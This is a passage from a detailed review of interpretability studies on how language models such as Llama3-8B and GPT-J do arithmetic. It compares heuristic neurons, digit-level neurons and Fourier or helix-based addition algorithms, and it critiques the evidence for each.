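The same held in the first layer, where about 1% of the neurons were enough. These neurons act on each number before attention has combined it with anything else. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the neurons add numerical information to the vector for that number. One responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers ending in 8.

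The whole circuit has far more than a few neurons, however, because the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 15 (counting from 0) keep all of theirs, roughly 14,000 in each. Most of these may well be dispensable too, but the pruning experiments don't test that. Nikankin and colleagues also report the quality of the pruned circuit as a normalised logit, not as the share of answers it gets right, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

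The paper's estimate that roughly 45% of the neurons are specific to one operation also seems too high. Its appendix gives the average overlap between two operations as 54%, calculated as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Two sets of 3,200 neurons would then share about 2,240, or 70% of each set, so on average at most about 30% could be unique to one operation. The 45% figure looks like 100% minus the 54% overlap, which would make it a share of the two sets combined, not of each set. Two operations, such as addition and subtraction, therefore probably share more neurons than the paper's main text implies.

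### What the neurons respond to

To see what a neuron does, Nikankin and colleagues drew its activation as a square map, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that responds to the size of the first number produces a band parallel to one axis. A neuron that responds to the difference produces a diagonal band. Looking through these maps, they settled on five types of heuristic:

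| Type | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the answer lies in an interval | subtraction, layer 24: answer between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a small number | multiplication, layer 30: multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | a number or the answer has certain digits in certain places | addition, layer 31: a 6 in the tens place of the answer |
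| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | subtraction, layer 30: promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | the answer is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | division, layer 24: answer 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The multiplication neuron responds when either number is a multiple of 13, and the ten number tokens that its value vector raises most are all multiples of 13, from 364 to 975. This rule is correct, since a product is divisible by 13 whenever one of its factors is, but it is not enough on its own to find the product.

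That neuron is close to what Nikankin and colleagues call a direct heuristic, in which the value vector raises the score of plausible answers. Other neurons respond to a property of one of the two numbers, and their value vectors often make no sense as a list of answers. The researchers call these indirect heuristics and suppose that they write features for later layers to use. For example, on addition prompts, one neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5. Of the ten number tokens its value vector promotes most strongly, nine end in 2. The neuron seems to pass on information about the input rather than promote an answer, because two numbers with remainder 2 add up to one that ends in 4 or 9.

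### How a neuron gets its label

Inspecting thousands of maps by eye would be slow and hard to repeat, so the researchers automated the labelling. For the neuron in layer 24, number 12439, and the rule "the answer lies between 150 and 180", it works as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation on every subtraction in the data.
2. Use the logit lens to find how much the neuron's value vector raises each number token.
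3. For each subtraction, multiply the activation by the value for the correct answer. The product estimates how much the neuron promotes the right answer to that subtraction. For indirect heuristics, skip steps 2 and 3 and use the activation alone.
4. Count the subtractions that satisfy the rule, and call this number $k$.
5. Take the $k$ subtractions with the highest products and calculate the share of them that satisfy the rule. If it is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

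With numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative answers, there are 45,451 subtractions, and 4,216 of them have an answer from 150 to 180. To get the label, the neuron must have at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 prompts in that range, so up to 40% of them can fall outside the rule. There are as many top prompts as prompts that fit the rule, so precision and recall both equal the score. The threshold corresponds to an F1-score of 0.6, compared with the 0.99 that Lin and colleagues required of their best detectors in Othello.

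How strict the 0.6 threshold is depends on the rule. Only 9% of subtractions have answers from 150 to 180, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would score about 0.09, far below the threshold. But half of all prompts satisfy "the first number is even", so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule, and a slight preference for even first numbers could raise its score above 0.6. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent list of correct labels for calibrating the threshold, and chose 0.6 by estimating by hand how many labels were wrong or missing.

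The procedure labelled 91% of the top neurons. Of those left over, some have maps with no pattern that a person could easily name.

A neuron can get several labels even if it does only one thing. One neuron in layer 31 has three labels for addition: answers from 240 to 270, answers from 250 to 300, and answers with a 5 in the tens place. Its top ten tokens are the numbers from 250 to 259. The natural description is "the answer is in the 250s", which fits all three labels, but the procedure doesn't test that interval. This neuron supports claim 2 more than its labels suggest. But "one neuron, one rule" has not been established for the layer 17 neuron above, or for neurons with no label.

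### Adding up to 158

For "226 - 68 =", the model first processes each number separately. The first-layer neuron for numbers ending in 8 should respond to 68. Attention then brings information about both numbers to the "=" position. There, a neuron in layer 17 responds when the second number is between 5 and 25 above a multiple of 50, and 68 is 18 above 50. This neuron's output isn't a list of answers, but later neurons promote specific ones. In layer 24, neuron 12439 responds to the difference and promotes the numbers from 150 to 180. In layer 30, another neuron responds to differences that end in 8 and promotes numbers with that last digit.

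These last two rules leave three candidates: 158, 168 and 178. A remainder rule could separate them. Suppose that a third neuron raises all numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and that the three neurons add 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores of the numbers they favour (the third neuron and all three amounts are invented):

| Token | In 150–180 (+0.4) | Ends in 8 (+0.5) | Remainder 2 (+0.3) | Total |
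|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 1.2 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 0.9 |
| 128 | no | yes | yes | 0.8 |
| 161 | yes | no | yes | 0.7 |

The correct answer leads, but not by much. A model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the ratio between two tokens depends on the difference of their scores. If these neurons were the only contributors, it would be

$$\frac{P(158)}{P(168)}=\exp\Big(\sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i\cdot(u_{158}-u_{168})\Big).$$

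A score difference of 0.3 makes 158 only 1.35 times as likely as 168. Ten neurons like the third one would raise the difference to 3, making 158 about 20 times as likely. Each addition to the score difference multiplies the probability ratio, so many neurons with small effects can together give 158 a high probability.

But this picture leaves out a step that is central to much of the dispute about algorithms. The neurons in layers 24 and 30 respond to the *difference* between 226 and 68, so that difference, or part of it, must already be available in their input.

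It is easy to imagine how a neuron could respond to the size of the answer. If one direction in the running state grows with the first number and another with the second, input weights of opposite sign give something proportional to 226 − 68, and the neuron only has to respond to a band of values. The last digit is harder to explain, because comparing the sizes of the two numbers isn't enough to get a final 8 from 6 minus 8. The network could use separate rules for pairs of digits, which would mean a bag of heuristics at every step. It could also represent remainders as angles and subtract one from the other, as in the helix account of addition. Nikankin and colleagues show which prompts activate the result neurons, but they don't trace the connections from the indirect heuristics to the direct ones, so their maps fit both possibilities.

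### Knocking out one type of rule

The maps and the value vectors are observations. To test whether the heuristics cause the answers, the researchers set the activation of every neuron with a given label to zero, for instance all the neurons for an even first number. They measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfy the rule and on 100 that don't, and repeated this for each heuristic. The averages after the knockout were:

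| Operation | Prompts that satisfy the rule | Prompts that don't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% | 24 points |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| Division | 78% | 91% | 13 points |

Overall, accuracy on the matching prompts fell by 29 points from an average of 95%. (Since the researchers sampled prompts that the model had answered correctly, one would expect a start of 100%. The 95% matches the model's accuracy on all prompts, so the true drop may be a little larger.)

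In addition and subtraction, the neurons clearly matter more for prompts that match their labels than for other prompts. The difference is much smaller in multiplication, where the model also needs more attention heads and makes more mistakes. Perhaps the categories fit multiplication less well, or the rules overlap more, but the results don't show which explanation is right.

The model still gets about two thirds of the matching prompts right, and Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why. First, some heuristics have low recall. For example, a neuron labelled "even first number" doesn't activate on many prompts with an even first number, so removing it can't hurt accuracy on those prompts. Second, each prompt satisfies several unrelated rules, so when one is removed, the others still promote the right answer. In the example above, removing the remainder rule would leave 158 tied for the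 lead with 168 and 178, and removing the range rule would leave it tied with 128.

Partial damage is consistent with a bag of overlapping rules, but also with a mechanism that only partly depends on these neurons, so this experiment can't settle claim 1 by itself. The same was true of the single detectors in Othello-GPT.

### Knocking out many rules for one prompt

The next experiment handles the overlap by testing each prompt separately. For "226 - 68 =", for example, the researchers listed all the heuristics that the two numbers and the answer satisfy, then removed the neurons that best matched them, up to a fixed number. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those matched to heuristics that the prompt doesn't satisfy. Both sets of neurons belong to the circuit, so the comparison tests whether the labels identify the right neurons for the prompt, not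 just whether the neurons matter for arithmetic.

In all four models, removing the neurons with matching labels reduced accuracy far more than removing the others, and the gap was wider in Llama3-70B than in Pythia or GPT-J. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer, or about 450 across the 18 layers involved, brought accuracy close to zero. These neurons were chosen without looking at their activation on the prompt itself.

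This is the study's best evidence that heuristics drive the answers. The labels alone are enough to predict which neurons a given calculation depends on, which would be unlikely if the theory of what the neurons do were wrong.

But the researchers need the correct answer to choose the neurons. For this prompt, the list includes neurons that respond to answers between 150 and 180 and to answers ending in 8, and that directly raise the score of 158. Removing enough of them would lower that score even if an earlier, compact procedure had computed the exact difference and the late neurons only translated it into token scores. So the experiment supports the claim that the model writes its answer through many partly specific neurons whose contributions add up, but it is weaker evidence that no algorithm feeds those neurons.

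The critic's procedure is hypothetical, whereas anyone can inspect the neurons, and that is a fair point in the paper's favor. But the paper's title denies that there is an algorithm, and supporting that denial also requires evidence about the steps before layer 24.

### Why the model makes mistakes

A model that relies on a bag of heuristics should fail in recognisable ways, because it answers correctly only when enough of its heuristics point to the right token. Nikankin and colleagues tested two versions of this idea on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers.

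Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right. This suggests that the errors don't come from having too few heuristics, because wrong answers should then occur on prompts that match few of them.

The other possibility is that the rules apply but promote the correct token too weakly, because a neuron doesn't activate when it should or because its value vector gives that token a low score. The researchers multiplied each heuristic neuron's activation on the prompt by its value for the correct token and summed the results. The sum was slightly higher on prompts the model answered correctly. They conclude that mistakes come mainly from rules promoting the correct token too weakly, not from a lack of rules.

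The conclusion is plausible but rests on a slight difference between two groups of 50. The totals also leave out what the same neurons contribute to the score of the strongest rival answer, and whether the model says 158 depends on how far the score of 158 exceeds that rival's. A prompt that satisfies many rules could have several strong candidates, which might explain why wrong answers have more matching neurons, but nobody has checked this here.

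### How the heuristics develop in training

A model might start with one method of arithmetic and later replace it with another. Other researchers have found compact algorithms in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, so it is reasonable to look for one in a language model too, perhaps early in training, before other demands displace it. EleutherAI's Pythia models suit this search because their developers published snapshots from many points in training. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest snapshot they considered good enough at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

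They first checked how many of the final heuristic neurons already had the same label in earlier snapshots. The share rose gradually, so individual neurons acquire their rules over a long period and tend to keep them.

Earlier snapshots also contain heuristic neurons that later lose their role. To measure how much these matter, the researchers compared the circuit's faithfulness with all of a snapshot's heuristic neurons and with only those that survive to the end. On average, the survivors accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution, and the neurons that later lose their role accounted for the rest.

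Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the knockout by prompt in every snapshot, with 50 correctly answered prompts per operation. Removing the matching neurons always lowered accuracy much more than removing random heuristic neurons, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer again brought accuracy close to zero. On their project page, they say this makes a separate algorithmic mechanism unlikely at any stage of training.

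The results do count against one specific account, in which the model first relies on different components and later switches to the heuristic neurons. If those components had still been producing answers on their own at step 23,000, the knockout should have left some accuracy. The results don't cover the first 23,000 steps. They also share the weakness of the knockout by prompt, which would have missed any procedure that worked through the same output neurons. Finally, Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right at the end of its training, so it is unlikely to have learned a general method for arithmetic even if some other language model has.

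Nikankin and colleagues infer from the models' reliance on heuristics that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, rather than adjustments to the activations of a finished model. Their own results suggest that a less drastic change, using a larger model, might also help. Llama3-70B seems to use the same kind of mechanism as Llama3-8B, yet it gets 99% of the multiplications right, compared with 84% for the smaller model. A larger set of heuristics can evidently be much more accurate, at least for numbers up to 300, although the larger model does worse on division.

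### Limits of the design

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories after looking at the maps, and that a network may divide up the problem in ways that people wouldn't recognise as categories. They suggest that the unlabelled neurons could also turn out to be heuristics if someone found the right description. This is possible, but it makes claim 1 harder to refute, because a neuron without a recognisable rule would then not count against it.

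The other limit is that all four models treat a number like 226 as one token. Column subtraction needs the digits 2, 2 and 6, so these models would first have to recover them. A model that splits numbers into single digits receives them directly and writes its answer one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the same analysis might lead to different conclusions for such a model. Part of the apparent reliance on heuristics may therefore come from the way these models tokenize numbers, just as part of Othello-GPT's may come from its having only eight layers.

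The prompts also all have the same format, with a number, an operator, a number and an equals sign, so a neuron labelled "answer between 150 and 180" could depend on that format as much as on the arithmetic. Stolfo and colleagues had found that half of the 400 most influential output entries in GPT-J's layer 19 stayed the same when they wrote the numbers as words. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the heuristic neurons themselves depend on format, using the same problems in symbols, text and code.

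## Whether the same arithmetic neurons serve equations, word problems and code

If the heuristic neurons hold general rules about numbers, Llama3-8B should also use them when "226 - 68 =" is rewritten as a word problem about cookies or a line of Python. If each new wording instead uses different neurons, the small share of neurons cited in support of claim 3 is partly an artefact of the test.

Naganna and colleagues ran their comparison on three Llama 3 base models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each format, they used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and ranked the late-layer MLP neurons at the last token first by attribution and then by activation patching.

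The three rankings overlap most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less in longer lists, so the formats tend to share the neurons that matter most and differ more in the lower-ranked ones. In Llama3-8B, the researchers labeled a shared set of 733 to 803 neurons for each operation.

They then set every late-layer MLP neuron except the shared ones to its average. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, at most 3.5% of a layer, brought faithfulness close to that of the full model. For multiplication and division, faithfulness recovered more slowly as more neurons were kept. When they instead ablated only the shared neurons, faithfulness fell quickly in all formats, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

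This is good evidence against the artefact, at least for addition and subtraction. But both tests leave the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they cover only the last part of the calculation.

### Different routes to the same neurons

The earlier part does seem to depend on the format. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the least communication between tokens that still lets Llama3-8B do arithmetic. Their stripped-down model works in three stages:

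1. After the first 15 layers, they replace the state at each token with its average over prompts that have the same token in that place but other numbers elsewhere. The state at "226" still reflects 226 and the general form of the prompt, but nothing about 68.
2. In the next two layers, the last token may read from all the others.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token works alone. (It may still attend to the marker at the start of the text, without which the model breaks down.)

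On sums of three numbers, this version still answers 99.5% of the prompts that the full model gets right. Mamidanna and colleagues then applied it, unchanged, to other wordings of two-number problems:

| Wording | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Bare equation | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| "The sum/difference of … and … is" | 100% | 100% |
| Question with "Answer:" | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add/subtract …, you will get" | 99.5% | 90.5% |
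| Word problem about cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Python program | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The full model solves over 99% of the word problems and programs, so the restrictions cause the collapse. Mamidanna and colleagues infer that these formats need extra components for understanding natural language or code. I suspect the collapse is partly due to missing information about the particular numbers. The restrictions remove such information when it travels early or through other tokens. In a story, for example, the word "cookies" could pick up the number in front of it, and the last token could read it from there. The averaged states should still contain whatever the story implies about adding or subtracting, because the averages come from prompts with the same wording.

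Either way, the result is compatible with the formats sharing neurons. Naganna and colleagues left the early layers and all attention unchanged, whereas Mamidanna and colleagues restricted them. The formats can use different routes to bring the numbers to the last token and then use the same neurons to process them there.

### Repairing a failed prompt

Models often solve a problem in one format and fail it in another. For example, Llama3-8B gets 96.9% of multiplication problems right as Python code, 75.4% as bare equations and 65.3% as word problems. When a model fails in one format, it might be using different neurons, or it might be using the same neurons but activating them wrongly.

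To find out which, Naganna and colleagues copied activations between formats. Suppose the model gets "12 * 34 =" wrong but the Python version right. They would copy the shared neurons' activations from the Python run into the failed run and check whether the model now answers 408.

For addition and subtraction, this repaired more than 97% of the failures with about 50 neurons per layer. For multiplication, it repaired 80–85%, whether the donor was code or a word problem. For division, it repaired about 90% when the donor was a word problem, but the results with code were erratic and got worse as more neurons were added. Random neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly come from the activation states of one shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

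This inference is doubtful because the donor run has already solved the problem. Once the researchers overwrite a neuron's activation, the neuron no longer responds to the failed prompt. Its output is the same as in the donor run, and if that output raises the score of 408, the overwriting gives the failed run the answer. The control with random neurons can't rule this out, because random neurons wouldn't carry the answer.

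There is good evidence that these neurons carry the answer. Of the labels on the shared addition neurons, 75% to 81%, depending on the format, describe the answer rather than the two numbers being added. The same-answer patching experiments by Stolfo and colleagues in GPT-J also support this.

In the matched runs, the donor's answer and the correct answer are the same number, so a successful patch could have either restored a method or copied a result. A donor with different numbers would be more informative. If the activations from 21 × 17 make the model answer "12 * 34 =" with 357, the neurons carried a finished result. The repairs do show that the late layers can use the shared neurons' output in either format, but this is evidence more about how the model writes down an answer than about how it computes one.

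### Transferring a sum instead of an answer

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by copying between questions with different kinds of answers. They compared how Llama-3.1-8B, a successor of Llama3-8B, handled plain sums and questions like "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

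For each task, they used training to find a subspace of the running state that carries the result. Then they patched this subspace from "6+8=" into unrelated questions about months. At layer 18, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. If the patch had carried a finished answer, the model should have answered "14". Equivalent patches for weekdays and hours also worked at least 40% of the time.

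In the opposite direction, patching from the August question into a plain sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both answers, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. So the wordings share an intermediate sum, and later layers turn it into the form the question requires.

The same experiment shows where some errors arise. Patches from month questions that the model gets wrong still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. One question it gets wrong is "twenty months after October", for which the correct sum is 30. When the patch produced the correct sum, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result to a month. Copying late activations from a successful run might well repair such a failure, even though the shared addition neurons did not cause it.

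Few neurons seem to do this addition. Feucht and colleagues picked the neurons in layer 18 whose value vectors lie largely within the trained subspaces, and found 28 for plain sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons on the three shorter lists are also among the 28. Setting the 28 to zero lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Removing the other neurons in that layer instead left accuracy at 86%.

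Which neurons are identified depends somewhat on the method. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by attribution instead. Its top 40 for addition include 17 of the 28, and its top 40 for weekdays include 14 of the 15.

### Whether the neurons keep their rules

A neuron can matter in every format and still respond to different things in each. Naganna and colleagues therefore applied the matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues separately to each format and compared the labels. For Llama3-8B they report:

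| Operation | Shared neurons | With a label | Same labels in all three formats | Average similarity of two formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 0.67 |

On average, only 30.6% of the neurons have exactly the same labels in all three formats. The last column gives a more lenient measure of similarity, the number of labels a neuron has in both of the formats being compared divided by the number it has in at least one. For example, a neuron with "answer in a range" and "answer has a remainder" in equations, and the same two plus "operand in a range" in code, scores 2/3 but isn't an exact match. The average similarity is 0.75.

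Both figures are hard to interpret. Exact agreement is a strict test, because a neuron that scores 0.61 on a rule in one format and 0.59 in another gets the label only in the first, as the threshold is 0.6. The observed agreement is still far above the 3% or so expected by chance. The similarity score overstates the consistency across formats, because even random labels score fairly high. When Naganna and colleagues shuffled the labels among neurons, the average similarity was 0.37, compared with 0.66 for the real labels in that version of the calculation. For multiplication, the shuffled labels reached 0.57.

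Two details weaken the case further. The percentages seem to leave out neurons without any label, including 190 of the 784 for addition. Counting these neurons as failures would lower the average exact match from 30.6% to about 24%. The labels also cover broad families, so a neuron that responds to multiples of 5 in equations and multiples of 13 in code would be labeled "remainder" in both.

So the evidence that the formats share neurons is much stronger than the evidence that they share heuristics. The neurons' roles are clearly related across formats, but for most of the neurons, these results don't establish the kind of fixed rule that claim 2 requires.

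### Describing the neurons by digits

The labels may be unstable partly because ranges and remainders are the wrong way to describe the neurons. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that the neurons work on separate digit positions, so that in 347 + 231 one group handles 7 + 1, another 4 + 3 and a third 3 + 2. A neuron for answers from 900 to 999 would then belong to the hundreds group, and a neuron for even answers to the units group. They inspected the 20 most digit-sensitive neurons per group and layer in Llama3-8B and found examples of both kinds. Neuron 12439, with its range from 150 to 180, fits this account less well because it would need both the hundreds and the tens digits.

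To form the groups, Baeumel and colleagues measured how much each neuron's average activation differs between digit pairs, relative to how much its activation varies when the pair stays the same. They then swapped one group's activations between two sums. Putting the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change only the last digit, giving 573.

In Llama3-8B, the swap produced exactly the intended number in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70-billion-parameter version, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Because the swap transfers a partial result from a run with different numbers, it can't be copying a whole answer, but it may still be copying a finished digit.

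These sums involved no carrying. In a further test, the units group came from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens. The patched model favoured 572 over 582, so the group transferred the last digit but not the carry. Some other part of the network must handle carries, so digit groups alone can't do ordinary addition.

Together, the groups also make up a large share of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama3-8B, averaging 60.3%. This doesn't necessarily contradict claim 3, because Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons that respond to digits, and many of these may have little effect on the answer.

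Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, instead chose neurons by their effects and needed far fewer neurons. They used activation patching to pick 320 neurons in the later half of Llama3-8B. Setting these to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons had no effect.

The matching procedure labeled only 66 of the 320 neurons when its rules were single digits of the answer. Yet a linear classifier could read each digit from all 320 activations with more than 90% accuracy. This counts against claim 2, at least for digits, because the information is present but mostly not in neurons that each stand for one digit.

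Du and colleagues used the classifier's weights to rank the neurons for each digit, then tried to change specific digits in the model's answer. To turn 136 into 137, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for a final 6 and set the top 50 for a final 7 to their average activation on sums ending in 7. This worked in 81.4% of cases for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens, but only 39.0% for the hundreds, even with 100 neurons. It also worked less often for subtraction (61.4% for the last digit, with 150 neurons) and in two other Llama models (49.4% and 42.3%).

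The average over many sums contains no particular answer, so the experiment shows more specific control than a transplant from a solved prompt. The method still acts on the output, however, and the researchers choose the digit. When they used it to correct the model's own mistakes in the last digit, it fixed 213 of 388, but they had to know the right digit in advance.

The success rate depended on which digits were swapped. Changing a final 9 to an 8 worked in 98.0% of cases, but changing it to a 4 worked in only 21.9%. Changing it to a 0 worked in 99.4%, although 0 is the digit furthest from 9 in size. Du and colleagues suspect a link to the way the model represents numbers. On a circle of ten digits, 9 is next to 0 and opposite 4, whereas separate detectors for each digit would not explain why 9 should be close to 0 and far from 4. There are exceptions to the pattern, since 2 and 7 are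 also opposite each other on the circle, yet changing 2 to 7 worked in 83.8% of cases.

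## Addition as rotation: the case for a compact algorithm

Du and colleagues found it much easier to change a final 9 into a 0 than into a 4, as if the ten digits lay on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models do place numbers on circles, and add two numbers by adding their angles. If they are right, one short procedure handles every sum, and many neurons that look like heuristics are parts of that procedure.

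### Small networks that add on a clock

The idea comes from networks trained only on modular addition, in which the count returns to zero after a fixed number of steps. On a clock, for example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it only memorized these sums, but after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

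Its method, the Clock algorithm, has three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The network picks a whole number $k$, sets $w=2\pi k/113$, and stores the number $a$ as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$.
2. Add the two angles, using the identities
$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the score
$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$
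which is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

The third step needs only fixed weights, since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each candidate. The second step is harder because it multiplies one input by the other.

On a single circle, several candidates score almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds up waves at five frequencies (values of $k$), which all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues found that the network got much worse when they removed any one of these frequencies from the scores, but that removing everything else reduced its loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%.

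For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. Someone who plotted such a neuron's activation against the two numbers being added would see regular stripes and could easily describe them as a rule about those numbers. So even when researchers understand a network's compact algorithm well, the neurons that carry it out can look like local rules.

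The training task alone doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that one with fixed attention avoided the multiplication. It averaged the two points on the circle instead. The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between the two angles, so doubling that direction gives their sum. The drawback of this "Pizza" algorithm is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two points move apart, and the score shrinks with it:

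$$\left|\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 lies opposite 7 and 2 lies opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With only one circle, the network of Zhong and colleagues got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. Each circle helps with pairs that the others can't distinguish, much as overlapping heuristics cover each other's gaps, but the network runs the same procedure on every circle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the doubling step as numerical integration, in which the contributions of many neurons add up to an approximate integral.

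### Waves in language models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on questions like "Put together 15 and 93". It reached 99.74% accuracy on held-out questions. They then applied the logit lens to each block's output and found two kinds of contribution. Some blocks raised the logits of all numbers near the answer, 108. Others raised the logits of all numbers that had the same remainder as the answer when divided by a particular number. For example, the MLP block in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers.

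To separate the two kinds, Zhou and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which rewrites any pattern over the numbers as a sum of waves. A wave with a period of 10 peaks once every ten numbers, for example at 8, 18 and 28. The scores consisted mainly of a few waves. The long waves gave the approximate size of the answer, and the short ones, with periods around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, determined its remainders. For "15 and 93", the five largest waves were enough to identify 108.

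In this model, the MLP blocks mostly handled size and the attention blocks mostly handled remainders. Removing the short waves from the MLP outputs, or the long ones from the attention outputs, did not hurt performance.

A copy that started from random weights learned only the long waves and was less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues gave such a copy the number embeddings (starting vectors) from a model trained on text, it reached perfect test accuracy. A model evidently learns from ordinary text to represent numbers by waves, which it can then use for addition.

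But a model can have the waves without adding by rotation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds Fourier structure in number representations across language models, but a linear classifier can separate the numbers by remainder only with certain combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and training method. Models trained from scratch to add single-token numbers can also learn several strategies. Showing that a model adds by rotation therefore requires testing how it uses the waves.

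### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With a short instruction before the sum, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Nikankin and colleagues gave GPT-J a much harder test, with larger numbers and no instruction before the sum. Most of Kantamneni and Tegmark's detailed analysis covers GPT-J, whose MLP neurons have a simpler activation formula than Llama's.

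After GPT-J's first layer, the state at a number's token has two kinds of structure. Along its main direction of variation it grows almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. It also contains waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because we write numbers in base 10. Their formula for the state at the number $a$ is

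$$h_a\approx C\,B(a),$$

$$B(a)=\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\Big).$$

$B(a)$ has nine entries, one for the linear term and two for each of the four periods, and the fitted matrix $C$ maps them into the model's 4,096-dimensional state. The result is like an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while climbing at a steady rate, except that it has four circles, one for each period, sharing the same climb.

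The test was activation patching. Suppose the model is running on "12 + 59 =". The researchers replace its state at "12" with what the formula gives for 36, and measure how much the score of 95 rises. They compared the helix with other ways of approximating the true state, averaging over 100 pairs of prompts and taking the best layer for each:

| What they patched in | Rise in the right answer's score (logit) |
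|---|---|
| The full original state | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
| Principal components (PCA) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix has 86% of the effect of the full state. It does better than PCA, which picks the directions along which the states vary most, whatever those directions represent. This is strong evidence that the model uses the helix when it adds. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers worked on the remaining 20%, so the formula's flexibility can't explain the result. Removing the helix directions from the state also damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.

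The helix fits less well outside addition and subtraction. It did worse than PCA on three other tasks: dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder (4.55 against 5.24), multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), and solving "x − a = 0" for x (4.56 against 4.77). For division it did no better than the polynomial, which has no circles. Numbers in GPT-J must therefore have some further structure that the helix leaves out.

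### Working out 36 + 59

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four stages:

1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLP blocks of layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

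For 36 + 59, the third stage would have to add these angles:

| Period | Degrees per unit | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 | odd |
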